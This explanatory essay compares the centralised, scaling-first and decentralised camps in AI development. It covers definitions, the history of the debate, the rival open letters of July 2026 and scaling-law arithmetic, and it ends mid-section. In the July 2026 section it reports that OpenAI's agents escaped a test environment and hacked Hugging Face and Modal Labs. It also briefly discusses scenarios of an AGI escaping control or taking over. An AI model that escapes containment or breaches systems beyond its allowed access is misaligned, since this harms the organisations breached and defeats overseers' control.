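# Decentralised or scaling-first AI development: the two camps, their forecasts and their values

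## Two forecasts and two value judgements

People who work on AI strategy disagree about how many independent actors will build the most capable AI systems, and about how many should. On the decentralised path, many independent actors build, own, modify and control capable systems. On the scaling-first path, the few developers who can run the largest training efforts lead AI development, and safety depends mainly on them and their overseers. Each path has advocates who think the technology is heading that way and that it should. The first claim is a forecast and the second is a value judgement, and a person can hold either without the other.

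### The basic terms

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a question or an image, into outputs, such as an answer or a prediction. Developers train a modern model on very large quantities of data instead of writing its rules by hand. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to reduce its mistakes. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

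Much of that money pays for compute, meaning both the amount of calculation used to train or run a model and the chips that perform it. Compute matters to the dispute because of scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's error and its size, data and training compute. If more compute reliably produces a better model, the richest developers can take the lead by buying more of it. The relation has become less simple, however. Bengio and colleagues note that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training and from extra compute when the model is used, and less from size alone.

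A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models existing at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no threshold of size or compute, and predicts that the boundary will move. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, cited in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), instead sets a fixed threshold, defining a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second without pause would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips would take about four months.

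The definition of "frontier" affects the argument. If it is a fixed threshold, the number of frontier developers can grow every year as chips get cheaper. If it is relative to the best models, somebody is always in front, and the claim that only a few developers will be at the frontier risks being true by definition. The forecast worth debating is how far behind the other developers will be, for how long, and whether a model some months behind the best can still do the things that people hope for or fear.

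Developers also differ in what they release. A closed model, such as Claude or GPT, stays on servers its developer controls, and users reach it only as a service, often through an API (a programming interface). Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Open source is a stricter standard. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term for releases that include the training data and code, so that other people can study or repeat the work. He counts the research institute Ai2's OLMo models as open source, but Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models as open-weight only. Few releases meet the stricter standard. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source.

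Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system that matches or surpasses humans at all or almost all cognitive tasks. Much of the dispute is about who would have AGI and whether their rivals would have it too. In a unipolar world one actor holds decisive AI capability, and in a multipolar world several rival actors do. Allison Duettmann heads the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on decentralised AI. Her *Multipolar AI is Underrated* (2025) treats the two worlds as ends of a spectrum. The unipolar extreme is a single superintelligent system under one global authority, which keeps order through surveillance and enforcement. At the multipolar extreme, AI agents, people and hybrids of the two cooperate through shared protocols, institutions and norms. A world in which a few governments each run a nationalised AI project would fall in between.

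This spectrum does not correspond exactly to the two paths. If scaling-first development left four companies far ahead of everyone else, the outcome would still be multipolar as long as none of them could overpower the others.

### What "centralised" can mean

Duettmann raised a further difficulty in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *How Will We Cooperate with AIs?* Centralisation, she said, might mean that one company, one AI system or one government gains a great deal of control, and it is hard to tell centralised from decentralised without first choosing which level to look at. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found similar confusion around the word "democratisation". AI companies used it to mean wider use of AI, wider participation in development, wider sharing of profits and a public say in governance. These aims can conflict. For example, if the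 public wants access to a dangerous system restricted, a government that restricts it makes governance more democratic but development less so.

Six dimensions cover most of what people mean in the present dispute:

- Where the chips are. A model can run on machines all over the world although its developer trained it in a single data centre. The supply of chips has a bottleneck of its own, since most of the graphics processors that run AI models are Nvidia's, as NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* points out.

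- Who trains. One company usually does. There are exceptions: the start-up Hugging Face coordinated over 1,000 volunteers who developed BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, with money from the French government.

- Who holds the weights. For a closed model, that is the developer. For an open-weight model it is everyone who has downloaded a copy.

- Who may modify them. Possession and permission can come apart. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to academics and others case by case, and a week later, as Seger and colleagues recount, somebody had leaked them to a public file-sharing network.

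- Who captures the income. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, gives figures from Vercel, a company whose platform lets developers choose among hundreds of models. By September, open-weight models processed more than 71% of the text on that platform and received about 23% of the estimated spending. Vercel's customers are not the whole market. Among US enterprises, three providers have roughly 88% of production usage through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose author works for the AI company Reflection and argues for open weights.

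- Who governs, in the sense of deciding which models people may build and release, and under what rules. Anyone can host and customise Qwen or DeepSeek models, but the firms that make them answer to Beijing's laws and content rules, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* stresses.

Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models that Meta released on 10 August 2026, shows that one product can score differently on these dimensions. Meta designed the models to run on a laptop (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, 2026). Anyone may hold and change the weights, and the chips that run the models can be anywhere. But Meta alone trained them, and users do not get all the ingredients that went into making them, according to The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026). Users therefore cannot repeat the process to make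 a successor.

Giving a model away costs Meta little because it earns its money from advertising, not from selling access to models. According to NDTV, the free model also undercuts competitors who charge. Meta could decide whether and when to publish the model, and with which safeguards, but after the release nobody could recall the weights. Bengio and colleagues count this among the distinctive risks of open-weight models, along with safeguards that users can more easily remove.

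Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay on the same day arguing that superintelligence should reach everyone, as personal computers and the internet did (summarised in PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg's Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*). The Lowy Institute's *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not yet for everyone* replied that the issue is who controls the distribution, under what safeguards and for whose benefit. The two positions are compatible as stated, because Zuckerberg's claim is mainly about use and the reply is about governance. Much of the wider dispute is also between compatible positions on different questions.

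### What each camp claims

The scaling-first camp expects a few developers to lead, because few can pay for ever larger training efforts. It also thinks this would be safer, because fewer people would have dangerous capabilities and overseers would have fewer places to watch. The decentralised camp expects capability to spread through open weights, cheaper methods and specialised systems, or at least believes it still can. It thinks a world with many builders would be better, mainly because no company or government could then use AI to dominate the others.

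The value judgements get most of the public attention. *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (Asawa and Gonzalez, 2026) describes two camps that differ mainly over what they fear. One fears that bad actors will misuse powerful models, wants access tightly regulated, and often sees AI development as a race against authoritarian rivals. The other regards the safety warnings as fearmongering, sincere or not, that restricts competition and concentrates power in a few laboratories. Asawa and Gonzalez consider both fears legitimate.

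Duettmann is unusual in separating the forecast from the judgement. In 2025, when a growing number of predictions put something close to AGI two to five years away, she observed that most plausible scenarios of that kind ended in centralisation. AI companies worked closely with a government or came under its ownership in the hopeful scenarios, while a single AGI escaped control in the bad ones. She thinks people favour the unipolar scenario because it seems more likely and because it seems safer, and she considers each reason separately.

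She lists the safety risks of both multipolar and unipolar worlds. A multipolar world risks the spread of biological and cyber weapons, repeated takeover attempts, and coordination failures in which everyone's self-interest leaves everyone worse off. A unipolar world risks the permanent entrenchment of one set of values, corruption at the top, and a single point of failure. She offers mostly questions about likelihood, such as whether efficiency gains could offset the advantage of centralised compute, and calls this part highly speculative. She concludes that multipolar scenarios deserve more attention than they get, but does not claim that they are better or more probable.

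Duettmann finds the popularity of the unipolar scenario odd, given how many unaddressed risks it has. But the number of risks is a poor measure of the total danger, because one of them, such as an engineered pandemic, could outweigh all the others. She concedes that the risks of the unipolar and decentralised scenarios are hard to weigh against each other. Her separation of forecasts from value judgements holds up better. Listing the benefits of decentralisation does not show that it is realistic, and evidence that training costs keep rising does not show that a few developers would use the resulting models well.

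### Crossing the two questions

If the forecast and the value judgement are independent, there are four possible positions. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, holds one of them fairly plainly. It reports that open models have "caught up" on capability and price, with a gap to the closed leader that "resets every release cycle", and it wants people to own their AI rather than rent it. The ranking it reproduces from the testing firm Artificial Analysis is slightly less favourable to open models, since the top four models on 1 September 2026 were all closed.

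Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI development, is close to the opposite corner. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him in September 2025, describes his concern about a world where a handful of superintelligent systems effectively control everything, from robot armies to the information people see. He hopes instead for a future with international agreements on AI development, hardware checks to enforce them, and democratic processes to choose the systems' values. He puts the odds of this better future at roughly 25–30%. These measures focus more on governing powerful systems tightly than on increasing the number of developers, so he belongs nearer to the "few" column. The fit is loose, because he wants many people to have a say in governance. Duettmann, Asawa and Gonzalez all describe the purer position, that having fewer developers is safer, but don't name anyone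 who holds it.

The mixed positions are less familiar. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety, expects the largest systems to stay ahead and wants power over them to be dispersed, as he explains in *All Watched Over* (2026). No one clearly holds the remaining combination, that capability will spread and that few developers would be better. The nearest is *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. It describes open-weight models catching up with closed ones within a few months, and proposes that developers base any release of weights on demonstrated safety and the risks of the context. That would limit who holds the most dangerous models, but it is not an argument for having few developers.

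| | A few developers would be better | Many developers would be better |
|---|---|---|
| Capability will concentrate | Kokotajlo, loosely, as interviewed by Rodriguez | Barak |
| Capability will spread | No clear holder; CFG comes nearest | Mozilla |

Barak's cell best shows that the forecast leaves the value judgement open. He calls himself as "scaling law pilled" as anyone. Computers became small and cheap in the 1970s, but he observes that AI systems are growing larger and moving into ever bigger data centres. The few parties able to afford them might capture all the economic value they generate, and he worries that concentrated power could be the default path. A scaling-first forecaster could agree with all of this. But Barak denies that anything follows about what people should accept, and says that scaling "does not determine the social or economic outcome". Citizens and legislators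 can still decide how to trade efficiency and safety against individual autonomy, and he wants them to give no party a monopoly on intelligence.

Barak can expect training to stay with a few organisations and still want access and governance spread widely, because these are separate dimensions of centralisation. But his essay doesn't explain how access and governance would spread. If only a few organisations can pay for training, everyone else depends on what those organisations choose to release or are legally required to share.

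The forecast does not settle which world is better, but it does affect what it would take to get there. If capability spreads by itself, supporters of decentralisation mostly need governments not to interfere, while their opponents need an enforcement scheme. If capability concentrates, supporters need institutions strong enough to counteract the economic pressure to concentrate. Asawa and Gonzalez, who see the best models moving out of reach for most would-be builders, propose well-funded public-interest institutions that would work at the frontier and share knowledge responsibly, without always releasing weights. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving AI companies antitrust protection for cooperating on security. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

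## How the camps formed and who belongs to them

The dispute predates today's large models. In the mid-1990s, the Extropians mailing list brought together technological optimists who wanted to overcome biological and political limits on human life. Members who later disagreed about who should build advanced AI already expected that someone would build it. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, names three members who went on to shape the field: Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a leading voice on AI risk, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The economist Robin Hanson was also on the list, as were several cryptographers whose ideas fed into digital money.

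### One winner or many, 2005 to 2016

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the word "singleton" for the unipolar extreme, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could challenge. Bostrom also allowed for a singleton without a ruler. If people treated followers of a certain moral code better than everyone else, everyone might benefit from adopting it, and the result could be coordinated action across the world. A singleton could therefore contain a huge variety of independent agents, and it need not come from a single AI developer.

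Bostrom thought a good singleton could stop arms races and keep one state or group from using a decisive technological lead against the rest of humanity. The main danger was that a whole civilisation would go bad if its singleton did. A badly run state today may lose people to emigration, lose ground to competitors or learn from better-run neighbours, but a singleton would have no other states around it. He suggested that a good singleton might deliberately keep different societies alive inside it, though this safeguard would depend entirely on the singleton itself.

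He kept his forecast separate from this weighing of benefits and risks. He thought Earth-originating intelligent life would more likely than not eventually form a singleton, partly because human groups had grown from bands to nation states to international bodies. That trend is weakened as evidence by the rise in the number of sovereign states in the twentieth century, as empires broke up. The forecast also has no date, so we can infer little from it about who will build AI in the next ten years. He briefly described a more relevant mechanism, in which an agency with a decisive lead in AI uses that lead to stop others from catching up.

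In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about how such a lead could arise. Yudkowsky had once wanted superhuman AI as fast as possible (Justen quotes him in 1998 calling this the "Interim Meaning of Life"), but by 2008 he feared it. He expected that an AI able to improve its own design would use each improvement to find the next. One project's AI might then go from below human ability to far above it in weeks or less, before any rival could respond. His favourite evidence was the human brain, which differs little from a chimpanzee's by evolutionary standards but has had far greater effects.

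Hanson thought intelligence came mostly from a large stock of specialised tools and knowledge, which no single team could produce alone. Farming and industry had each sped up economic growth many times over, and the gains had spread because people copied and traded. The main disagreement was over how much of an AI's ability would come from a few insights that one team could keep to itself, and how much from inputs scattered across the economy.

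Later events partly supported both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Fairly simple general learning methods produced broad abilities, which fits Yudkowsky's picture better. But those methods needed text written by millions of people and chips from a worldwide supply chain, and several companies have stayed close to one another in capability, which fits Hanson's better. Neither man made the cost of training central to the debate, but it has since become central.

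When OpenAI was founded in December 2015, its position was close to Hanson's. According to Justen, Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded it to stop Demis Hassabis of DeepMind from creating an "AGI dictatorship". OpenAI promised in its founding announcement to distribute AI broadly and evenly, and the founders told interviewers that many AI systems, held by many people, would keep the occasional abuser in check.

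The blogger Scott Alexander objected the same month, in an essay titled "Should AI Be Open?". He argued that the value of openness depended on how fast AI would improve. The founders' plan could work, he granted, if AI improved slowly and many roughly equal systems existed at once. But if Yudkowsky was right that the first system to pass a threshold would overpower everything else, publishing everything would hand the lead to whoever took the fewest precautions. A careless team could take the published design and switch it on while a careful team was still making its system safe.

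The article persuaded at least one of OpenAI's founders, its research director Ilya Sutskever. He wrote to his colleagues about it in January 2016, in an email that OpenAI published eight years later. He thought it would make sense to become less open as the technology came closer, and that the "open" in the name meant sharing AI's benefits but didn't oblige OpenAI to share the science. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm to raise money for compute. The best-known attempt to decentralise AI had become a scaling-first company, partly out of fear of a careless rival and partly because it needed the money.

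### The argument becomes political, 2022 to 2025

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 brought these questions to an audience beyond blogs. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. At about the same time, a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was forming on Twitter. Its followers thought catastrophic risk was a fantasy and wanted faster progress with little regulation. According to Justen, one of their complaints was that established companies were using talk of safety for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect those companies from smaller rivals and open-source developers. The decentralised camp still makes this complaint more often than any other.

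In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published an essay called "My techno-optimism". Unlike the accelerationists, he took the risk of extinction from AI seriously, but he did not want a central authority to prevent it. He proposed speeding up defensive technologies that need no such authority, and called this programme d/acc. People who feared both runaway AI and concentrated power could now use that name for their position.

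Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the opposite view in "Situational Awareness" (June 2024). He estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each improving roughly threefold a year, which together multiplied "effective compute" about tenfold. Extending the trend, he found AGI by 2027 plausible. He wanted the laboratories to guard their secrets from China, and he expected the US government to take control of the effort by 2027 or 2028. His essay is one of the clearest examples of both predicting and recommending concentration. His AGI forecast rests on the growth of effective compute, but predicting that a government will take over private laboratories requires a separate argument about politics.

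In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. Supporters of open models took R1 as proof that a challenger with fewer chips could compete and give its work away. But Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in an essay that month that limits on chip exports to China had become more important, because they would largely determine whether the world became unipolar or bipolar. Altman conceded that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, and the company released open-weight models that August.

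The Foresight Institute's work on multipolar futures, including the 2025 essay by Duettmann discussed above, dates from the same year but has older roots. Eric Drexler co-founded the institute in 1986, and Bostrom cited him, among other writers, for the idea of a decisive technological lead. Duettmann calls for more attention to multipolar scenarios, which is a more modest aim than Buterin's programme.

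### The open-weights letter of July 2026

Two scares in July 2026 led to two open letters within four days. Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that policymakers in Washington had raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

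"Open Weights and American AI Leadership" came first, on 24 July. The original document, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), carries 25 signatories, among them Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Mozilla, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. They made four main requests of policymakers:

- Give start-ups and researchers more access to compute.

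- Invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks.

- Avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

- Deal with unlawful extraction from closed models through targeted laws and contracts, without sweeping limits on distillation (the training of one model on another's outputs).

The signatories also claimed that openness makes AI safer, because more people can find and fix flaws. They appealed to American competitiveness but, as Shepard noticed, did not mention China or Moonshot.

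The letter is vague about the frontier. The signatories ask policymakers to keep "the frontier plural", but also recommend reserving "frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and running smaller, specialised models everywhere else. Someone who expects three or four companies to train all the largest models could agree with that recommendation. Most of the letter is about who may hold, modify and run models, and only the requests on compute and shared training assets deal directly with who can train them.

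The number of signatory organisations grew quickly. It was 77 in the marketing-news site PPC Land's report on Amodei's reply of 27 July, 235 on 2 August in Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*, and above 270 on 3 August in the version on Microsoft's site, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend after publication, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Amazon, SpaceX and Modal are also on the longer list but were not among the original 25. With Modal's signature, both companies Axios named as victims of OpenAI's agents had signed in favour of open weights.

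Reports differ on whether xAI, Musk's AI company, signed, because the lists of signatories include its owner, SpaceX, but not xAI itself. Axios called Anthropic the only frontier laboratory to decline, which is correct if SpaceX's signature covers xAI.

Amodei's post set out Anthropic's position. He agreed with much of the letter but disputed its safety claims, and he denied ever having called for a ban on open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that he was answering an accusation that Anthropic wanted to shield its closed models from competition.

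### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July employees of AI companies published a much shorter statement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in full in his commentary *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees argued that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may need more time, they argued, but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

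The workers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they want the option of a pause, with support from a third party, rather than a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The wording attracted people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. It also postponed the hardest questions, such as what the tools would measure and who would decide to use them.

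The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the public list on the day of publication (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Just under half worked at Anthropic. The named signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. By 2 August the total was 1,324, and Willison counted Sutskever, who now has his own company, among them.

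OpenAI signed the open-weights letter as a company. It also endorsed the pacing statement, promising to work with other laboratories and "the open-source community". Anthropic endorsed only the pacing statement. Google and Meta signed the open-weights letter as companies, while some of their staff signed the pacing statement as individuals.

| Company | Open-weights letter | Pacing statement (staff signatures on 28 July) |
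|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Declined | Company endorsed it; 533 staff |
| OpenAI | Signed late | Company endorsed it; 330 staff |
| Google | Signed late | 191 staff |
| Meta | Among the first 25 | 62 staff |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Signed by 3 August | No staff on the list |

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* remarked that the statement came days after the same laboratories had championed openness. The two positions are compatible, because a government could leave most open models alone and still build the means to slow the few largest projects. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* makes a similar point as a criticism, arguing that the letters concern different levels of the industry and together lead to a two-tier arrangement in which customisable AI is everywhere but only a few own the most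 powerful systems.

The two letters could still conflict later. If an open-weight developer gets close to the frontier, a slowdown would have to include that developer to slow the frontier, and this would be one of the restrictions that the open-weights signatories want to avoid. The two groups of signatories would then disagree about whether the restriction was "premature".

A signature on the pacing statement is poor evidence that someone wants few developers, because some who signed it hold views usually found in the decentralised camp. Luke Drago, of the AI company Thinking Machines, said that many proposals for a slowdown "centralize control of AI into a few hands". He signed because he thought a mechanism created in an emergency would be worse than one prepared carefully. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced capabilities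 into private systems that few people can use or inspect. Barak, who expects capability to concentrate and wants power dispersed, also signed.

### Who belongs to each camp, and what they stand to gain

The open-weights list gives a fair picture of the decentralised camp's commercial wing. It includes chipmakers (Nvidia, AMD, Intel), companies that publish open models (Mistral, Arcee AI, Reflection) and many smaller software firms. Their commercial interests are fairly clear. Shepard notes that open-weight models could increase worldwide use of AI and therefore Nvidia's chip sales. Truthout adds that Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the cloud computing market. A business that switches from a paid closed model to an open one still has to run it somewhere. Open models give software firms a cheaper option and help them negotiate with more expensive suppliers. Venture capital funds own shares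 in many of these firms.

The cryptography and civil-liberties wing is older and has less commercial interest. It includes Buterin and two signatories, Nous Research and Prime Intellect, that work on training models across scattered machines. Cryptocurrency businesses such as Coinbase, another signatory, could profit if AI agents came to rely on decentralised networks and payments. The civil-liberties groups mostly fear surveillance and control over speech. One of them, the Center for Democracy & Technology, joined Mozilla in March 2024 in asking the US government to protect openness in AI.

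Frontier laboratories make up the core of the scaling-first camp, and their commercial interest is just as clear. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earn money from access to closed models, and competing free models push prices down. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May 2026 and was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios. Amodei wrote that barring US businesses from using Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, though he said this had never been his goal. Truthout suspects that the pacing statement also benefits the leading companies in a subtler way, because they become hard to replace if governments need them to define the dangers and help write the rules.

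National-security strategists are a looser group. Aschenbrenner is the best-known of those who want a concentrated American effort. He started an investment firm focused on AGI, which gives him a financial stake in his forecasts. But worry about China does not determine which camp a person belongs to. Justen observes that some people want to beat China by denying it advanced chips, while others want to do so by selling chips freely. The open-weights signatories also make an argument based on national strength.

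Only part of the AI safety community leans towards the frontier laboratories. Justen describes a split over Anthropic. People close to the funder Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, tend to see Anthropic as the cautious developer that a dangerous field needs. They think it can do safety research on the most advanced systems, set standards that rivals feel pressed to match, and warn governments early. People close to Yudkowsky tend to see it as one more company building something that could kill everyone. Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, was an early investor in Anthropic, and his stake is worth more than $500 million. The stake reportedly moved into a separate nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Justen discloses working for an employer that receives money from Coefficient Giving.

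Both sides have a lot of money at stake, but a motive for saying something has no bearing on whether it is true. Nvidia would sell more chips if open models spread, but whether those models help defenders more than attackers depends on facts about software and biology. Anthropic would gain from weaker competition, but its revenue does not affect whether anyone can recall a dangerous model after its release. Consistently dismissing positions as sales pitches would also mean rejecting both camps, although one of them must be right on some of these questions.

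When readers have to take someone's word, the speaker's stake is a reason to want independent confirmation. This applies when a laboratory reports an alarming result from a model that nobody outside can examine, or when a chip seller predicts savings for its customers. A speaker's stake is less useful for predicting their position. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all depend on closed models, as Axios points out, yet two of them signed the open-weights letter. Perhaps they saw little risk in signing, since the letter doesn't commit them to release anything.

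### Why Tegmark's division is a different one

In October 2025, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed another way to divide people into camps. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* quotes him as saying that Camp A wants to race to superintelligence safely. Its members typically think that superintelligence is inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B doesn't want to race at all, because superintelligence might be uncontrollable, or lead to extinction or a 1984-style state.

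Tegmark asks whether anyone should be building superintelligence under present conditions. That is separate from the question here, which is how many should build advanced AI. Among those who want to press ahead, Aschenbrenner prefers one national effort and the accelerationists prefer many developers. People who refuse to race can also differ. One might accept a single internationally supervised project after a long halt, and another might want a permanent ban on superintelligence with weaker AI tools available to everyone. Camp B's own reasons can support either position, since fear of extinction is a common argument for fewer developers and fear of a 1984-style state is a common argument for more.

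Governments could verify a halt more easily if a few companies owned all the large data centres. People who join Camp B because they distrust concentrated power may therefore have to accept some concentration, or a powerful inspectorate, to get the halt.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, written as a reply to Tegmark, rejects the idea of opposed camps. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination, and Plan 2 is to make the outcome go well even if the race continues. A person can support both and work on whichever seems more promising. One commenter objected that the plans do compete, because somebody who has given up on stopping the race has a reason to speed up. The pacing statement gives the reply some support, because in 2026 Amodei and many senior researchers at competing companies asked for the tools that Plan 1 would need. By contrast, Tegmark said he had invited the heads of all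 the US frontier companies to sign a 2025 statement against building superintelligence, and none did. But preparing to slow down is a much smaller commitment than agreeing not to build superintelligence.

### What researchers think

Nobody seems to have published a survey asking a representative sample of AI researchers whether development should be more or less centralised. The nearest evidence is a 2023 survey by Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, who invited 92 experts from AGI laboratories, universities and civil society and received 51 replies. Respondents rated 50 statements about what the laboratories should do and on average agreed with each one, including that laboratories should not open-source powerful models unless they can show that doing so is sufficiently safe. But the sample was small and hand-picked, and someone who wants hundreds of competing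 developers could also agree with the statement about open-sourcing.

The signature counts are weak evidence of what individual employees think. By the evening of 28 July, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed the pacing statement, according to figures compiled by the researcher Andrew Trask and reproduced by thezvi. The staff totals come from LinkedIn and include all kinds of employees, and the statement was at most a day old. Those who hadn't signed might have disagreed with it, not wanted to appear on a public list, or not heard of it. The open-weights letter is even less informative about individuals, because companies signed it and their employees may disagree.

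## Why scaling may leave only a few developers at the frontier

Forecasters who expect a few developers to stay in front argue that more training compute lowers a model's error by a predictable amount, and that lower error brings abilities customers value. They also argue that each further improvement costs far more than the last, and that few organisations can pay for it. Some expect the lead to grow, because the leaders' own models will do more and more of the research.

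### How compute lowers error

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its error, or loss, is high when it gave little probability to the token that actually came next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted one formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

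- L is the loss at the end of training.

- E is the loss that would remain however far a developer scaled up, because text is partly unpredictable.

- N is the number of parameters, which are mostly the model's weights.

- D is the number of tokens in the training data.

- A and B are constants that set the size of the two reducible parts of the loss.

- α and β are exponents that set how fast those parts shrink as N and D grow.

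The number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model is usually estimated as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct its weights. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla on that basis. It had 70 billion parameters and about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so its training took roughly 6 × 10²³ operations. California's legal threshold for a frontier model is about 170 times higher.

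The published constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula. They found that the original search for the best constants had stopped too early. The original margins of error were also so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The new exponents are about 0.35 for α and 0.37 for β.

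With these exponents, loss is lowest for a given C when N grows roughly as C^0.51 and D as C^0.49. Both reducible terms then shrink as C^−0.18, because αβ/(α + β) is about 0.18. Ten times the compute multiplies them by 10^−0.18, or 0.66, so the reducible error falls by about a third. Hoffmann and colleagues' own constants would give a 30% reduction, so the correction makes little difference here.

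For Chinchilla, the refitted formula gives a total loss of about 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the compute would cut the reducible part to 0.10 and the total to 1.92, raising the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token from 13.9% to 14.6%. Halving the reducible part would take nearly fifty times the compute.

The formula may not be final. *Skaling* (2026) presents an alternative that, on one collection of training runs, predicted larger models with about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error. But the two did about equally well on the furthest extrapolations from those runs. Predicting frontier models also requires extrapolating far, because they are much larger than the models used to fit the original formula.

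### From lower error to useful abilities

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy. A small change, like the rise from 13.9% to 14.6%, can therefore reflect a large change on the few tokens that depend on knowledge or reasoning, such as the deciding step of a proof. The formula predicts the average loss but not which abilities will improve.

Long tasks make the relation between loss and ability even less direct. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about 8% of such tasks, while a model at 99% finishes about 61%. Steady improvement on single steps can therefore look like the sudden arrival of a new ability. How dangerous that ability is also depends on things the loss doesn't measure, including the tools a model can use, its safeguards, and the practical obstacles to misusing it.

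Test scores are closer to what customers care about. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In its data, ten times the training compute goes with about 15 more index points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. So measured ability also rises regularly with compute. This relation covers less of modern training than it might seem to, because developers have published little about how performance scales in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

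Whether buyers will pay enough for higher scores is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has been roughly tripling each year. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The leading developers still rely mostly on investors for funding, so for now the race depends on what investors expect future models to earn.

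### Who can pay for the next step

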